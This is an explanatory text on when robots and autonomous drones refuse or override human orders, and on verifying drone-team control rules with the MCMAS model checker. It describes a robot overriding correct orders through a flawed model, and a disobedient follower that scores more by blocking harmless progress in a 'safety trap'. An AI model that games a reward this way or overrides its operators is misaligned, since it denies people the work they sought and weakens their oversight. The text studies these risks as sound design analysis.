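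The result depends heavily on the robot's model being correct. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot whose model left out some of the features that mattered to the person became less obedient than it should have been, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features to the model made the robot more obedient, and it still outperformed one that always obeyed.

A planning agent could easily have the first problem. Suppose the silver commander keeps sending drones on a longer route because the direct one disturbs a rescue crew trying to sleep. If the agent's model has no feature for noise, it would treat the orders as mistakes and override them with growing confidence, and the noise would keep the crew awake.

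Milli and colleagues propose a test for whether a robot's model of a person's preferences is missing features. The robot obeys a number of trial orders (ten in their simulation) and checks whether any preferences it can represent would explain each one. If many orders remain unexplained, the model is probably incomplete and the robot should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that designers should make them err on the side of obedience for now.

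### Conditions for accepting an order

These models treat disobedience as a matter of value, but a robot may also have to refuse because it can't carry out the order or because the speaker has no standing to give it. *Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) lists five conditions that an order must meet before a robot accepts it. The table applies them to a drone.

| Condition | Question | A reason for the drone to refuse |
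|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Does the robot know how to do it? | It has no procedure for landing on a moving boat. |
| Capacity | Is it physically able to do it? | One of its motors has failed. |
| Goal priority and timing | Can it do it right now? | It is lowering medical supplies. |
| Social role and obligation | Does its role oblige it to obey this person? | The order comes from a bystander. |
| Normative permissibility | Would doing it violate a norm? | Its rotors could injure someone on a ladder. |

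The fourth condition concerns authority. In Briggs and Scheutz's system, a supervisor can give ordinary orders, but certain orders require an administrator. The drone team could likewise let a bronze commander order a closer look but reserve launching and landing for the silver commander. To show why roles matter, Briggs and colleagues describe a care robot that is supposed to stay in a common area but leaves because a resident asks for help elsewhere.

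The system combines the last two conditions in a rule. The robot adopts a goal if it has an obligation to do so and no permission to do otherwise. It has that permission if the goal is unsafe, meaning that it could harm any agent, including the robot itself.

Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated the rule with a small humanoid robot that sat down and stood up when told to. When the operator told it to walk forward off the edge of a surface, it refused because its sonar detected no support ahead. When the operator repeated the order, it replied that walking forward was unsafe. It obeyed only after the operator promised to catch it and gave the order again.

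The refusal was useful because the operator learned the reason and could remove it. But the robot accepted the promise without checking it, which would be dangerous for a drone whose commander was mistaken or lying. The word "possibly" is also too broad, because a drone could possibly harm someone on almost any flight. A designer would have to replace it with a probability and decide how much risk justifies a refusal.

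A robot can also object without refusing. Briggs and colleagues describe an experiment in which people told a robot to knock down towers of soda cans. The robot protested when they chose the red tower, which it had just finished building, and showed signs of distress after repeated protests. It complied after three repeated requests. The protests gave people time to change their minds but left the final decision to them.

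### Intelligent disobedience

A guide dog refuses to lead its handler into a road when a car is coming. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) uses this as a model for machines that disobey an instruction in order to serve the person who gave it. The paper extends Briggs and Scheutz's work on immediate orders to the plans behind them. For example, a guide robot may be able to take the next turn safely but predict that the route leads to a crossing its handler can't manage. It should suggest another route before they get there.

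Mirsky describes five steps, taken from earlier work with Stone:

1. Keep to a standing objective, such as the handler's safety.
2. Work out what the handler wants at the moment.
3. Infer how the handler plans to achieve it.
4. Check whether the plan is consistent with both objectives.
5. If not, mediate by asking a question, suggesting another plan or, if necessary, overriding the order.

The third step is the easiest to get wrong. In the driving experiments described earlier, software that wrongly inferred why an operator had stopped kept moving the robot away from what the operator was looking at. A machine acting on an inferred plan can make the same mistake with more confidence, so it should normally state its inference first. For example, it could say, "This route ends at a locked gate. Are you heading for the school?" The commander could then correct it about the gate or the destination.

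Mirsky also separates refusal from taking control. A dog that stands still at the kerb ignores an input, while one that pulls its handler round an obstacle briefly controls where both of them go. Mirsky places the second behaviour at a higher level of autonomy. It also requires more competence, because the dog must find a safe path as well as recognise an unsafe one.

### The intelligent disobedience game

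Hornig and Mirsky (2026), in *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, turn the guide dog example into a formal model. The leader (the handler) proposes an action, and the follower (the dog) then obeys or disobeys. If the follower disobeys, nothing changes and the leader proposes again.

The leader can recognise an action that reaches the goal immediately, but can't tell which of the other actions are harmful and which are harmless. The follower can distinguish all three kinds.

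| What happens | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| The follower obeys and the leader reaches the goal. | +1 | 0 |
| The follower obeys a harmful action. | −1 | −1 |
| The follower disobeys a harmful action. | 0 | +1 |
| The follower disobeys a harmless action. | 0 | −1 |
| The follower obeys any other harmless action. | 0 | 0 |

In a one-step game, the follower should disobey when the leader proposes a harmful action and obey otherwise. If an action that reaches the goal is available, the leader proposes it and the follower obeys. According to one sentence in the paper, the follower should also disobey when the proposed action is harmless but doesn't reach the goal, but the formula beside that sentence and the payoffs support obeying.

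Longer games can contain a safety trap, a set of situations in which no action reaches the goal and every harmless action leads to another situation in the set. The leader keeps proposing actions and the follower keeps blocking the harmful ones, so the two avoid harm but never reach the goal. Because the follower gains a point for every harmful action it blocks, it scores higher by staying in the trap than by reaching the goal.

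Hornig and Mirsky argue that the leader can prevent this by persistently proposing actions that reach the goal, since the follower loses a point each time it disobeys one. They conclude that if the goal is reachable, optimal play reaches it in finite time. The argument works when the goal is one step away but is weaker when it is more steps away.

Suppose a drone can move through a gap towards a casualty, into a courtyard with no safe way on, or into a power line, and the commander can't tell which move is which. If the software refuses the gap, it loses a point, and the commander may take the refusal as a warning and try the courtyard. The software obeys that order, then gains a point each time it blocks an attempt to leave through the power line. After blocking two attempts, its total is 1 point, compared with 0 for helping the commander reach the casualty.

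Removing the reward for blocking harm would remove this incentive, and the penalty for allowing harm would still make the software block harmful actions. But the software would also have to obey an order to enter the courtyard, because it loses a point for refusing a harmless action. To make a warning worthwhile, the designer could reward the software for reaching the casualty. This example suggests that the follower needs a reward for reaching the goal, although Hornig and Mirsky count it as an advantage that the follower needs none. The penalty for harm would then have to be large enough to stop the software from risking someone's safety to get the reward.

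Hornig and Mirsky assume that the world doesn't change while the follower disobeys, but acknowledge that real environments do change. A hovering drone uses up its battery, and a casualty's condition may get worse. The drone team could therefore limit how often the software may refuse without offering an alternative. After the second refusal, for example, the software might have to propose a safe route or report that there isn't one so that the silver commander can send a ground crew.

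### Robots that decide against instructions

Schermerhorn and Scheutz, in *Dynamic Robot Autonomy*, tested whether people would accept a robot that sometimes put the mission ahead of their orders. Ten students with no robotics experience each worked with a simulated robot on an imaginary planet. The students measured "rocks" by finding boxes and solving the multiplication problems inside. The robot had to find a place with a good signal and transmit the results within four minutes, or the run failed.

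Each student completed three runs with a robot that only followed orders and three with an autonomous one. Schermerhorn and Scheutz report that they balanced the order, which normally means that half of the students started with each version. A hidden assistant typed in what the students said, so that speech recognition errors would not look like disobedience.

The autonomous robot set each goal's priority by multiplying its importance by its urgency. Under the paper's printed settings, obedience has a constant priority of 600, while the priority of transmitting rises by about 3.07 per second. Transmitting therefore overtakes obedience after 196 seconds, as the paper describes. The search for a signal was supposed to overtake obedience after 150 seconds, but under the printed settings it does so after 190. When the robot refused an order, it apologised and explained what it was doing.

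| Measure | Autonomous robot | Obedient robot | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful transmissions (out of 3) | 2.6 | 0.8 | < 0.001 |
| Commands given | 54.4 | 79.9 | < 0.001 |
| Measurements completed | 6.4 | 6.4 | 0.5 |
| Correct measurements | 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.08 |
| "Helpful" (1–9) | 7.3 | 3.4 | 0.02 |
| "Acted like a member of the team" (1–9) | 7.0 | 3.5 | 0.03 |
| "Cooperative" (1–9) | 7.0 | 4.3 | 0.07 |
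| "Appeared to disobey my commands" (1–9) | 4.6 | 4.7 | 0.52 |

Nine of the ten students gave the autonomous robot an order that it refused, yet they rated it no more disobedient than the obedient robot. They may have forgiven the refusals because the robot explained them and was plainly helping. Students also seem to have counted other frustrations as disobedience, since they gave the obedient robot a score of 4.7.

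The improvement in transmissions is convincing, but the evidence that students calculated more accurately is weak. The *p*-values match one-sided tests, which detect a difference only in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give a *p*-value of about 0.17 for correct measurements.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of refusal. The autonomous robot searched for a signal and started transmitting without being told, and these actions alone could explain most of its success. A better comparison would include a robot that took the same initiative but always obeyed direct orders. The students' approval is also evidence only about a robot that was right, harmless and open about its reasons. Schermerhorn and Scheutz planned to test a robot whose independent decisions harmed the mission, and noted that people might be less tolerant of a disobedient robot in the same room.

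### Taking the controls from a pilot

On fighter aircraft, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control from the pilot and pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, reports that 75% of all F-16 pilot deaths result from flying into the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. In one case described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor*, the system rolled an aircraft upright after its pilot lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre.

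The off-switch argument does not support waiting for the pilot's approval here. An unconscious pilot can't answer, and one who has lost track of the ground is likely to answer wrongly. The pilot also almost certainly wants to avoid a crash. This case resembles the toddler in the car, except that the pilot is usually highly competent and is a poor judge for only a few seconds.

Refusing the pilot's commands wouldn't stop an aircraft's dive either. In Hornig and Mirsky's game, disobeying leaves everything as it was, but a diving aircraft keeps losing altitude. The system has to take control, which Flip-Team allows only the human to do.

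An automatic ground-collision avoidance system limits how much authority it takes from the pilot by waiting until the last moment to act. According to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, the system should activate only when required to prevent a collision. Suppose that in one steep dive out of 1,000 the pilot is incapacitated or hasn't noticed the ground, and that one alert pilot in 10,000 leaves the recovery to the last moment. Among dives that reach that moment, pilots who need rescuing outnumber alert ones by about ten to one. Waiting gives competent pilots time to act, and a pilot's failure to act by then is evidence that the pilot needs rescuing.

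Defence Blog reports that the system needs no action from the pilot but that the pilot can override it. It can therefore help an unconscious pilot and still let an alert one cancel a mistaken recovery. The drone team could copy this arrangement for power lines, where the commander might see that a supposed wire is a shadow. It would be less suitable for an approaching aircraft if the commander had no time to check.

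The number of lives saved is strong evidence that the system is useful, but it doesn't measure how often the system interrupts pilots unnecessarily. A team would need both figures to decide whether a similar system should take control earlier.

### Opposite orders over Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev Tu-154M collided near Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people (German investigation bureau BFU, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004). Both aircraft had TCAS, a system that warns crews of nearby traffic and tells them to climb or descend. Unlike Auto GCAS, TCAS left the flying to the pilots.

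Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet. The table gives the main events of the last minute.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic. |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend. |
| 21:34:56 | The Tupolev starts to descend. At about the same moment, its TCAS orders a climb and the Boeing's orders a descent. |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the order to the Tupolev. |
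| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* quotes the copilot pointing out that TCAS was ordering a climb, and the captain answering that the controller was guiding them down. According to *T154 / B752, en-route, Uberlingen Germany, 2002*, the crew acknowledged the controller's second order but did not report the TCAS instruction. The controller therefore didn't know that TCAS had given the two aircraft coordinated instructions.

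Either source of orders could have separated the aircraft if both crews had followed it in time. The danger came from mixing them.

| | Boeing stays level | Boeing follows TCAS and descends |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev follows TCAS and climbs** | They separate. | They separate. |
| **Tupolev follows the controller and descends** | They separate. | Both descend. |

The off-switch game has one person and one machine, so deferring to the person always means the same thing. Over Überlingen, the Tupolev's crew followed a person while the Boeing's crew followed a machine. The Tupolev's crew needed to refuse the controller's order, but they could be sure of that only if they knew which source the other crew would follow.

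A fixed priority solves that problem. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports Eurocontrol's position that TCAS instructions take precedence over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding terrain. The reason is that the two TCAS units had coordinated their instructions, and the controller lacked that information. The exception for terrain matters because an instruction to avoid another aircraft could send a crew into a mountain.

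The controller still needs to know what the crews are doing. A safety recommendation quoted in *Sky-crashGuide report released* (2004), a discussion on a pilots' forum, called for sending TCAS instructions to air traffic control automatically. This would spare a busy crew from reporting them by radio.

The two drone teams could face the same conflict. Suppose their drones are approaching each other and the software sends one up and the other down. If a bronze commander takes over the first drone and steers it down, both descend. Refusing the joystick input here protects the coordination between the two drones as well as one drone's path. Both teams would need to give that coordination the same priority, and the software should show each commander both manoeuvres, so that a commander who sees an obstacle below can warn the other team.

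## Checking a resolution rule with a model checker

A resolution rule determines whether a team grants, refuses, delays or forwards a request for control. The drone team's rule for manual control gives a bronze commander the joystick on request unless the drone is in its emergency-avoid state or its battery is too low. An emergency might begin just before the request, just after it, or while the commander is already steering. Engineers who test the rule in a simulator will see only some of these sequences and may miss the one that ends in a collision.

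Model checking covers every sequence of steps that a model allows. An engineer describes the team as a finite model and writes each required property as a logical formula. A program called a model checker then explores all the states the model can reach and reports whether the formula holds. If the formula doesn't hold, the program can usually produce a counterexample, a sequence of steps that leads to the violation.

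### States, transitions and operators

A state describes everything the model includes at one moment. If a drone is either normal or in an emergency, and a commander is watching, asking or steering, there are 2 × 3 = 6 possible states. A transition is a step from one state to the next. Most states have several possible next states, because the model does not specify whether an intruder will appear or what the commander will decide. A path is an endless sequence of states connected by transitions.

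To find the reachable states, the checker starts from the initial state and adds every state one step away. It repeats this from each newly added state until there are no new states to add.

The formulae use three operators about time and one about knowledge. The symbol → means "if … then" and ¬ means "not".

| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AG *p* ("always") | On every path, *p* holds in every state. | AG ¬(emergency and steering): the commander never steers during an emergency. |
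| AX *p* ("next") | *p* holds in every possible next state. | AX steering: the commander will be steering one step from now, whatever happens. |
| AF *p* ("eventually") | On every path, *p* holds at some point. | AF landed: the drone lands sooner or later. |
| K(*i*, *p*) ("knows") | Agent *i* knows that *p* is true. | K(commander, emergency): the commander knows about the emergency. |

Engineers often combine these operators. AG(*p* → AX *q*) means that whenever *p* holds, *q* holds one step later. AG(*p* → AF *q*) means that whenever *p* holds, *q* follows eventually, with no limit on how long it takes.

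Each agent has a local state, which is its own part of the overall state. An agent here knows *p* if *p* is true in every reachable state in which the agent's local state is the same as it is now. Suppose the commander's local state records only whether they are watching, asking or steering. A commander who is watching while the drone is in an emergency does not know about the emergency, because their local state would be the same if the drone were normal.

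This definition covers the information an agent has, whether or not a person notices it. In the experiment at ISAE described earlier, most operators did not understand that a battery fault was sending their robot home. If a model included the battery icon in the operator's local state, every operator would count as knowing about the fault.

### Interpreted systems and MCMAS

Abeywickrama and Ramchurn use MCMAS, a model checker for systems with several agents. Its models are interpreted systems, in which people, drones and software all have the same four parts. The tool's user manual, *MCMAS v1.2.2*, describes them as follows:

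- Local states are the situations the agent can be in. They are private, so the rules for one agent cannot refer to another agent's local state.
- Actions are what the agent can do. Every agent can observe every other agent's actions.
- The protocol lists the actions available to the agent in each local state. If it lists several, the checker explores all of them.
- The evolution function gives the agent's next local state, based on its current one and the actions of all the agents.

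In symbols, agent *i* has a set of local states *L<sub>i</sub>* and a set of actions *Act<sub>i</sub>*. Its protocol assigns a set of actions to each local state, and its evolution function is

τ<sub>*i*</sub> : *L<sub>i</sub>* × *Act*<sub>0</sub> × *Act*<sub>1</sub> × … × *Act<sub>n</sub>* → *L<sub>i</sub>*

Agent 0 is the environment, which can let other agents read some of its variables, such as wind strength. All agents act at the same time, and their local states together form the global state.

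Because local states are private, a commander's evolution function cannot include the condition "if the drone is in an emergency". It has to use a condition such as "if the drone is taking avoiding action". If no line of the evolution function applies, the agent's local state stays the same.

The manual's first example is a sender that transmits one bit over an unreliable channel. The sender repeats the bit until it receives an acknowledgement, and the receiver sends acknowledgements once it has the bit. At each step, the channel may carry messages in both directions, in only one direction or not at all. The sender, receiver and channel have 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 combinations of local states, but only 18 are reachable. For example, the sender cannot have an acknowledgement before the receiver has the bit.

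One formula in the example requires that on every path, the sender eventually knows that the receiver knows the bit. It is true only with a fairness condition, which restricts the check to paths on which the channel returns infinitely often to a state in which it works in both directions. Without the condition, the formula is false because the channel could block every message forever. Another formula requires that whenever an acknowledgement has arrived, the sender knows that the receiver knows the bit. It is true even without the fairness condition.

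The same distinction applies when a commander sends a request over a poor radio link. The team doesn't need to assume anything about the radio to prove that an acknowledged request reached the drone, but it has to assume that the link works from time to time to prove that a request will eventually get through.

### The control rules as formulae

In Abeywickrama and Ramchurn's model, a bronze commander's local states include monitoring the video, requesting manual control and having manual control. The request action moves the commander from monitoring to requesting. The commander's evolution function then applies the emergency and low-battery test to the drone's actions.

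*Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* gives two formulae for this rule. Without the prefixes that identify the commander and the team, they are:

| Formula | In words |
|---|---|
| AG(ManualControlRequest → AX ManualControlAllowed) | Whenever the commander requests manual control, the request is successful in the next step. |
| AG(ManualControlAllowed → AX ManualControl) | Whenever a request is successful, the commander has manual control in the next step. |

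Replanning takes a chain of eight formulae, which begins when drone 1 loses contact with the base station and ends with a new task for drone 2. The names in the table are shortened.

| Formula | In words: what must happen in the next step |
|---|---|
| AG(Dropout → AX StopCommand) | After drone 1 loses contact, the silver commander orders drone 2 to stop. |
| AG(StopCommand → AX(Standby and ReplanRequest)) | Drone 2 goes on standby and the silver commander asks to replan. |
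| AG(ReplanRequest → AX ReplanAllowed) | Drone 2's software allows the request. |
| AG(ReplanAllowed → AX ReplanRoutes) | The silver commander starts replanning. |
| AG(ReplanRoutes → AX CheckCommander) | The planning agent checks whether drone 2's bronze commander is busy. |
| AG(CheckCommander → AX PlanAllowed) | The planning agent finds that it may plan. |
| AG(PlanAllowed → AX PlanRoute) | The planning agent plans a route. |
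| AG(PlanRoute → AX MoveTowardsTask) | Drone 2 flies towards its new task. |

Other formulae cover general safety. If the wind, rain or visibility makes flying risky before take-off, the drones must be on the ground in the next step. If two planned routes overlap, the environment agent must notify the silver commander in the next step. A drone that detects an intruder or flies too high must start its emergency behaviour in the next step.

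### Eleven agents and 7 × 10<sup>38</sup> states

The complete model of the two drone teams has 11 agents and 31 formulae. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn report about 7.0 × 10<sup>38</sup> reachable states and a running time of 9.521 seconds.

Checking that many states one by one would take more than 10<sup>22</sup> years at a billion states per second. MCMAS avoids this by storing sets of states as ordered binary decision diagrams, which are graphs of yes-or-no questions. For example, the set of all states in which drone 1 is in an emergency includes every combination of the other ten agents' states, but its diagram needs only questions about drone 1.

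Each additional yes-or-no variable can double the number of states, and some sets of states have no compact diagram. But for a team of this size, an engineer can change a rule and check it again within a minute.

The number of states is a poor measure of how thorough the check was. Eleven independent agents with about 3,400 local states each would have the same number of combinations, and most of these could differ only in details that don't affect a control request. The model could still omit an important distinction, such as whether an intruder alarm is real or caused by mud on a sensor.

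### What the formulae prove

The first manual-control formula appears to contradict the rule it is meant to check. Under the rule, the drone's software rejects a request made during an emergency, but the formula requires every request to succeed in the next step, with no exception for emergencies.

Both can be true if a request made during an emergency never counts as a ManualControlRequest, so the formula doesn't cover it. The model could prevent the commander from entering the requesting state while the drone is avoiding an intruder, or the engineer could define ManualControlRequest to be true only when the drone is in a normal state.

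Abeywickrama and Ramchurn place the test later, between requesting control and having it. If that were the only test, a commander who requested control during an emergency would not have it two steps later, so at least one of the two formulae would be false.

Wherever the test is, the formulae cannot show that it works. Suppose an engineer deletes the emergency condition by mistake, so that every commander who asks gets the joystick. Both formulae would still be true, because each request would succeed and lead to manual control. They guarantee that a request leads to control, but the rule is that control is available *only* outside an emergency. A formula for that is

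AG(ManualControl → ¬(EmergencyAvoid or BatteryLow))

which means that a commander never has manual control while the drone is in either state. This formula would be false if the condition were missing, and the checker could produce a sequence of steps showing the failure.

The replanning formulae have the same weakness. Taken together, they require drone 2 to be flying towards a new task exactly eight steps after drone 1 loses contact, on every path. The drone's software never refuses, and the planning agent never finds the bronze commander busy. An engineer who wanted to verify that the rule protects a busy commander would need to check that the planning agent never plans a route for a drone under manual control:

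AG ¬(PlanRoute and ManualControl)

where both variables refer to the same drone.

The formula about knowledge doesn't match its description either. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn want a bronze commander to know, whenever the drone is in emergency avoid, that manual control is unavailable. The printed formula is

AG(ManualControlRequest → K(BronzeCommander, ManualControlAllowed))

Its condition is a request, not an emergency. In words, a commander who asks for control knows that the request will be successful. The property they describe would be

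AG(EmergencyAvoid → K(BronzeCommander, ¬ManualControlAllowed))

A misplaced bracket can also change a formula's meaning. After the silver commander's launch order, both drones should eventually launch. In the printed formula, "eventually" applies only to drone 1, so drone 2 would have to be launching at the moment of the order.

None of the printed formulae guarantees that a commander who is refused control will get it later. A rule that refused the same commander every time could satisfy all the formulae if refused requests did not count as requests.

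### A legitimate refusal as a counterexample

Abeywickrama and Ramchurn's counterexample concerns the failing drone that can reach only the team's hangar or a public car park. The drone may crash into the hangar only with the silver commander's permission. Four of the printed formulae express this rule, and one requires the commander to authorise or reject the crash in the step after the drone requests permission.

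MCMAS reported a violation of a property that requires the commander's authorisation and produced a sequence of steps in which the commander had rejected the request.

But the rule lets the commander reject it, and the formula about the commander's answer explicitly allows this. The rule therefore worked as intended. The violated property was too strong because it allowed no answer except authorisation.

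A counterexample shows that a model does not satisfy a formula, and a person has to decide which one to correct. If the engineer had assumed that the model was wrong and changed it until the property held, the verified model would have described a team whose commander could not refuse.

The four formulae also omit a case that the written rule covers, when the commander doesn't reply. The formula about the answer requires the commander to answer in the next step. To include silence, the engineer could add "no answer" to the commander's possible responses and require it to lead to the car park too.

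Abeywickrama and Ramchurn also use counterexamples to explain decisions. MCMAS can draw a counterexample as a graph and label each arrow with the actions that all the agents took in that step. An engineer can follow the arrows to see why the drone's software refused an action. MCMAS can also run a simulation in which the engineer chooses each step from the available transitions.

For a choice between harmful outcomes, the simulation shows which actions are permitted, which are forbidden and why, and which ethical principle was applied. If a control request is refused, it shows the reason. The engineer writes these explanations into the model in advance. The drone enters a state in which it evaluates the consequences, then another that contains the explanation. Several formulae check that each evaluation leads to the matching explanation. This guards against a drone doing one thing and explaining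 another, but it doesn't check whether the reason given is a good one.

Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) argue in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* that a regulator sometimes needs to consider why a system acted as well as what it did. For example, a car might break the speed limit because it has the wrong limit stored, or because speeding up seems the best way to avoid an accident. A drone might also refuse a commander because of either a real aircraft or a false alarm. Unless the model distinguishes the two, a counterexample will show "intruder detected" as the reason in both cases.

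### A model small enough to check by hand

A model with one drone and one commander is enough to show how a sensible rule can fail. The drone is in either a normal state or an emergency state. At each step, it either flies normally, which makes its next state normal, or takes avoiding action, which makes its next state an emergency. The model leaves this choice open, so emergencies can begin and end at any step.

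At the start, the commander is watching and the drone is normal. The table shows how the commander's state changes under a rule that tests for an emergency only when the commander asks.

| Commander now | Drone flies normally in this step | Drone takes avoiding action in this step |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | Watching or asking, as the commander chooses | Watching or asking, as the commander chooses |
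| Asking | Steering | Watching (the request fails) |
| Steering | Steering or watching, as the commander chooses | Steering or watching, as the commander chooses |

The team wants the rule to have three properties:

- **Safety:** AG ¬(emergency and steering). The commander never steers during an emergency.
- **Answer:** AG(asking → AX ¬asking). Every request gets an answer in the next step.
- **Access:** AG(asking → AF steering). Nobody who asks goes without control for ever.

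To check safety, we find the reachable states in rounds. Each pair gives the drone's state and then the commander's.

| Round | New states |
|---|---|
| Start | (normal, watching) |
| 1 | (emergency, watching), (normal, asking), (emergency, asking) |
| 2 | (normal, steering) |
| 3 | (emergency, steering) |
| 4 | None |

The state found in round 3 violates the safety property. Tracing the steps back gives the counterexample:

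(normal, watching) → (normal, asking) → (normal, steering) → (emergency, steering)

The commander made the request while the drone was operating normally, and the rule correctly granted it. The emergency began one step later, after the rule had stopped checking for emergencies. A simulation in which emergencies occurred only before requests would not have revealed the problem.

We repair the rule by changing the bottom-right cell of the table. If the drone takes avoiding action while the commander is steering, the commander now goes back to watching. The state (emergency, steering) is then unreachable, because every transition that leads to steering or continues it requires the drone to fly normally.

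The repair also lets a steering commander know that there is no emergency, because (normal, steering) is now the only reachable state in which the commander is steering. Under the original rule, a steering commander could not be sure that the drone was normal.

A commander watching the drone still doesn't know whether there is an emergency, because the commander's local state doesn't record the drone's visible actions. The property that Abeywickrama and Ramchurn describe, that the commander knows when control is unavailable, would therefore fail in this model. The property would hold if the commander's local state included an alarm that is on whenever the drone takes avoiding action.

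### A commander who is refused every time

The original and repaired rules both satisfy the answer property, because a commander who asks is either steering or watching one step later. Neither rule satisfies the access property.

To check "eventually", the checker starts with the set of states in which the commander is steering and works backwards, adding any state whose next states are all already in the set. Under the repaired rule, it cannot add (normal, asking) or (emergency, asking), because in either state the drone might take avoiding action and send the commander back to watching. A request therefore doesn't guarantee that the commander will ever get control.

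One reason is that an emergency might never end. We can exclude that with a fairness condition that the drone is normal infinitely often, but the property still fails because of this loop:

(normal, asking) → (emergency, watching) → (normal, asking) → …

The drone operates normally at every other step, but it is taking avoiding action each time the commander asks. With a real drone, this coincidence is unlikely to continue forever, but a flock of birds near a roof might have much the same effect for several minutes.

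A better remedy is to keep the request open by adding a fourth state for the commander, "on hold". A request made while the drone is taking avoiding action puts the commander on hold instead of sending them back to watching. The commander gets control once the drone is flying normally again. The table compares the three rules.

| Rule | Safety | Answer | Access | Access if every emergency ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
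| Tests only when the commander asks | Fails | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Tests at every step | Holds | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Tests at every step and keeps refused requests open | Holds | Holds | Fails | Holds |

The last column depends on an assumption about the world as well as the rule. Most intruders eventually leave, but a drone's battery does not recover in the air. If the battery is low, the commander might have to wait until the drone has landed and someone has recharged it.

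Fairness conditions can also hide problems. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn require that drones 1 and 2 return to flying towards a task infinitely often. If a crashed drone in a model could not return to a task, such a condition would exclude every path on which that drone crashed. Formulae about its crashes would then be true only because the remaining paths contained none. An engineer can test for this by adding a formula that should fail, such as "drone 1 never crashes", and checking that it does.

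"Eventually" is also a weak promise to a casualty on a roof, since a wait of a thousand steps would satisfy it. To require control within three steps, the engineer can write

AG(asking → AX(steering or AX(steering or AX steering)))

This fails under all three rules because an emergency can last longer than three steps. The team could guarantee it only by limiting how long emergencies last, which it cannot do. The team can instead guarantee an answer by a deadline and a fallback, such as passing the request to the silver commander.

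A rule that refused every request would satisfy both the safety and answer properties, so an engineer also needs to check that the commander can get control on at least one path. The formula is EF steering, where E means "on some path" and F again means "at some point". Both the repaired rule and the version with a hold satisfy it, because the commander gets control after asking if the drone keeps flying normally.

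### When the commander's tablet is one step behind

The repaired rule works because the commander's state changes in the same step as the drone's. MCMAS makes this possible by letting every agent observe every action at once. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn question how realistic this is and say they use the feature only where agents need to coordinate, but control requests require such coordination.

Suppose the signal that the drone is taking avoiding action reaches the commander's tablet one step late. The drone enters the emergency while the commander is still steering, so the safety property fails again until the commander loses control one step later. If a step lasts half a second and the drone flies at 10 metres per second, it travels 5 metres with the joystick still active.

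The team could prevent this by putting the test in the drone's software, which would ignore the joystick as soon as the drone starts avoiding something. The safety property should then refer to the input the drone is following, not to the commander's state. But for one step, the commander would think they were steering when they were not. This is a small knowledge conflict like those Pizziol and colleagues studied in autopilots, and the tablet would have to correct it quickly.

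### Situations outside the model

A proof applies only to the situations that the engineer put in the model. In Abeywickrama and Ramchurn's approach, the engineer lists the possible actions and consequences before the mission and fixes the utility of each consequence. If a drone encounters something that isn't on the list, the proof does not cover its response. The approach also leaves out disputes between two people, such as two bronze commanders who want the same drone.

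They suggest that reinforcement learning, in which software learns from trial and error, could help when the consequences are unknown, but MCMAS cannot verify learned models. A team whose planning agent relies on machine learning could still check its control rules by using a model in which the agent can propose any route at any time. The checker would establish whether the rules prevent the agent from interrupting a commander. The proof would hold however the agent had learned to plan, but it would not show that the plans were good.

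Even a complete model would not show whether a rule resolves a dilemma well. A checker can establish that the drone always asks before crashing into the hangar, for example, but not whether the rule is fair to the car owners. Ramchurn listed the lack of metrics for responsible AI among the open questions in 2018, and engineers using the later model must still judge the rule themselves.

The approach also needs testing with users. In the model, a commander can start steering within a few steps of requesting control and is ready to fly immediately, whereas a real commander needs time to understand the situation. Under the rule that keeps requests open, a commander who has waited two minutes might be looking elsewhere when the joystick becomes active. It would be safer for the drone to offer control at that point than to transfer it automatically.

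Abeywickrama and Ramchurn present their results as a step towards evidence for certification. Fisher and colleagues define certification as an independent body's determination that a system complies with regulations, which they describe as a legal rather than scientific assessment. They also note that engineers cannot yet turn written standards into formal specifications that tools can check. People still have to translate the rules into formulae, and the manual-control formulae show how translation can change the meaning. A reviewer could test the translation by removing the emergency condition from the model and running the checker again. If every formula still held, none of them would be checking that condition.

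## Verification when human behaviour is uncertain

A yes-or-no proof about a team is not very informative if the commander in the model never tires, misreads a screen or answers late. Suppose a drone asks the bronze commander for a decision, asks the silver commander if no answer comes within 20 seconds, and lands if neither replies. A model checker can prove that every request ends in an answer or a landing. If each commander has an independent 90% chance of answering in time, the drone lands without an answer once in 100 requests. If fatigue lowers each commander's chance to 63%, the drone lands without an answer about once in seven requests. The proof holds in both cases, even though the landings would repeatedly interrupt the tired team's search.

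### Probabilities for a tired or busy operator

In probabilistic model checking, the engineer attaches probabilities to some of the transitions in a model. A program then calculates how likely a formula is to hold, or the average of a quantity such as flying time. Some programs can also search for the strategy that gives the best result, a task called synthesis.

*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2015) applies this to a hypothetical surveillance mission. A drone flies itself around a road network with six waypoints while an operator steers its camera. If a picture is bad, the operator has the drone circle the waypoint again. The operator also picks the next road at three of the waypoints, and some roads pass through restricted zones where flying is dangerous.

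Workload, skill and fatigue all affect the probability that a picture is good:

- **Workload** is low or high with equal probability.
- **Skill** sets the probability of a good picture at each workload, such as 0.9 when it is low and 0.8 when it is high.
- **Fatigue** multiplies both probabilities by a discount, such as 0.7, once the operator has done a certain number of camera tasks.

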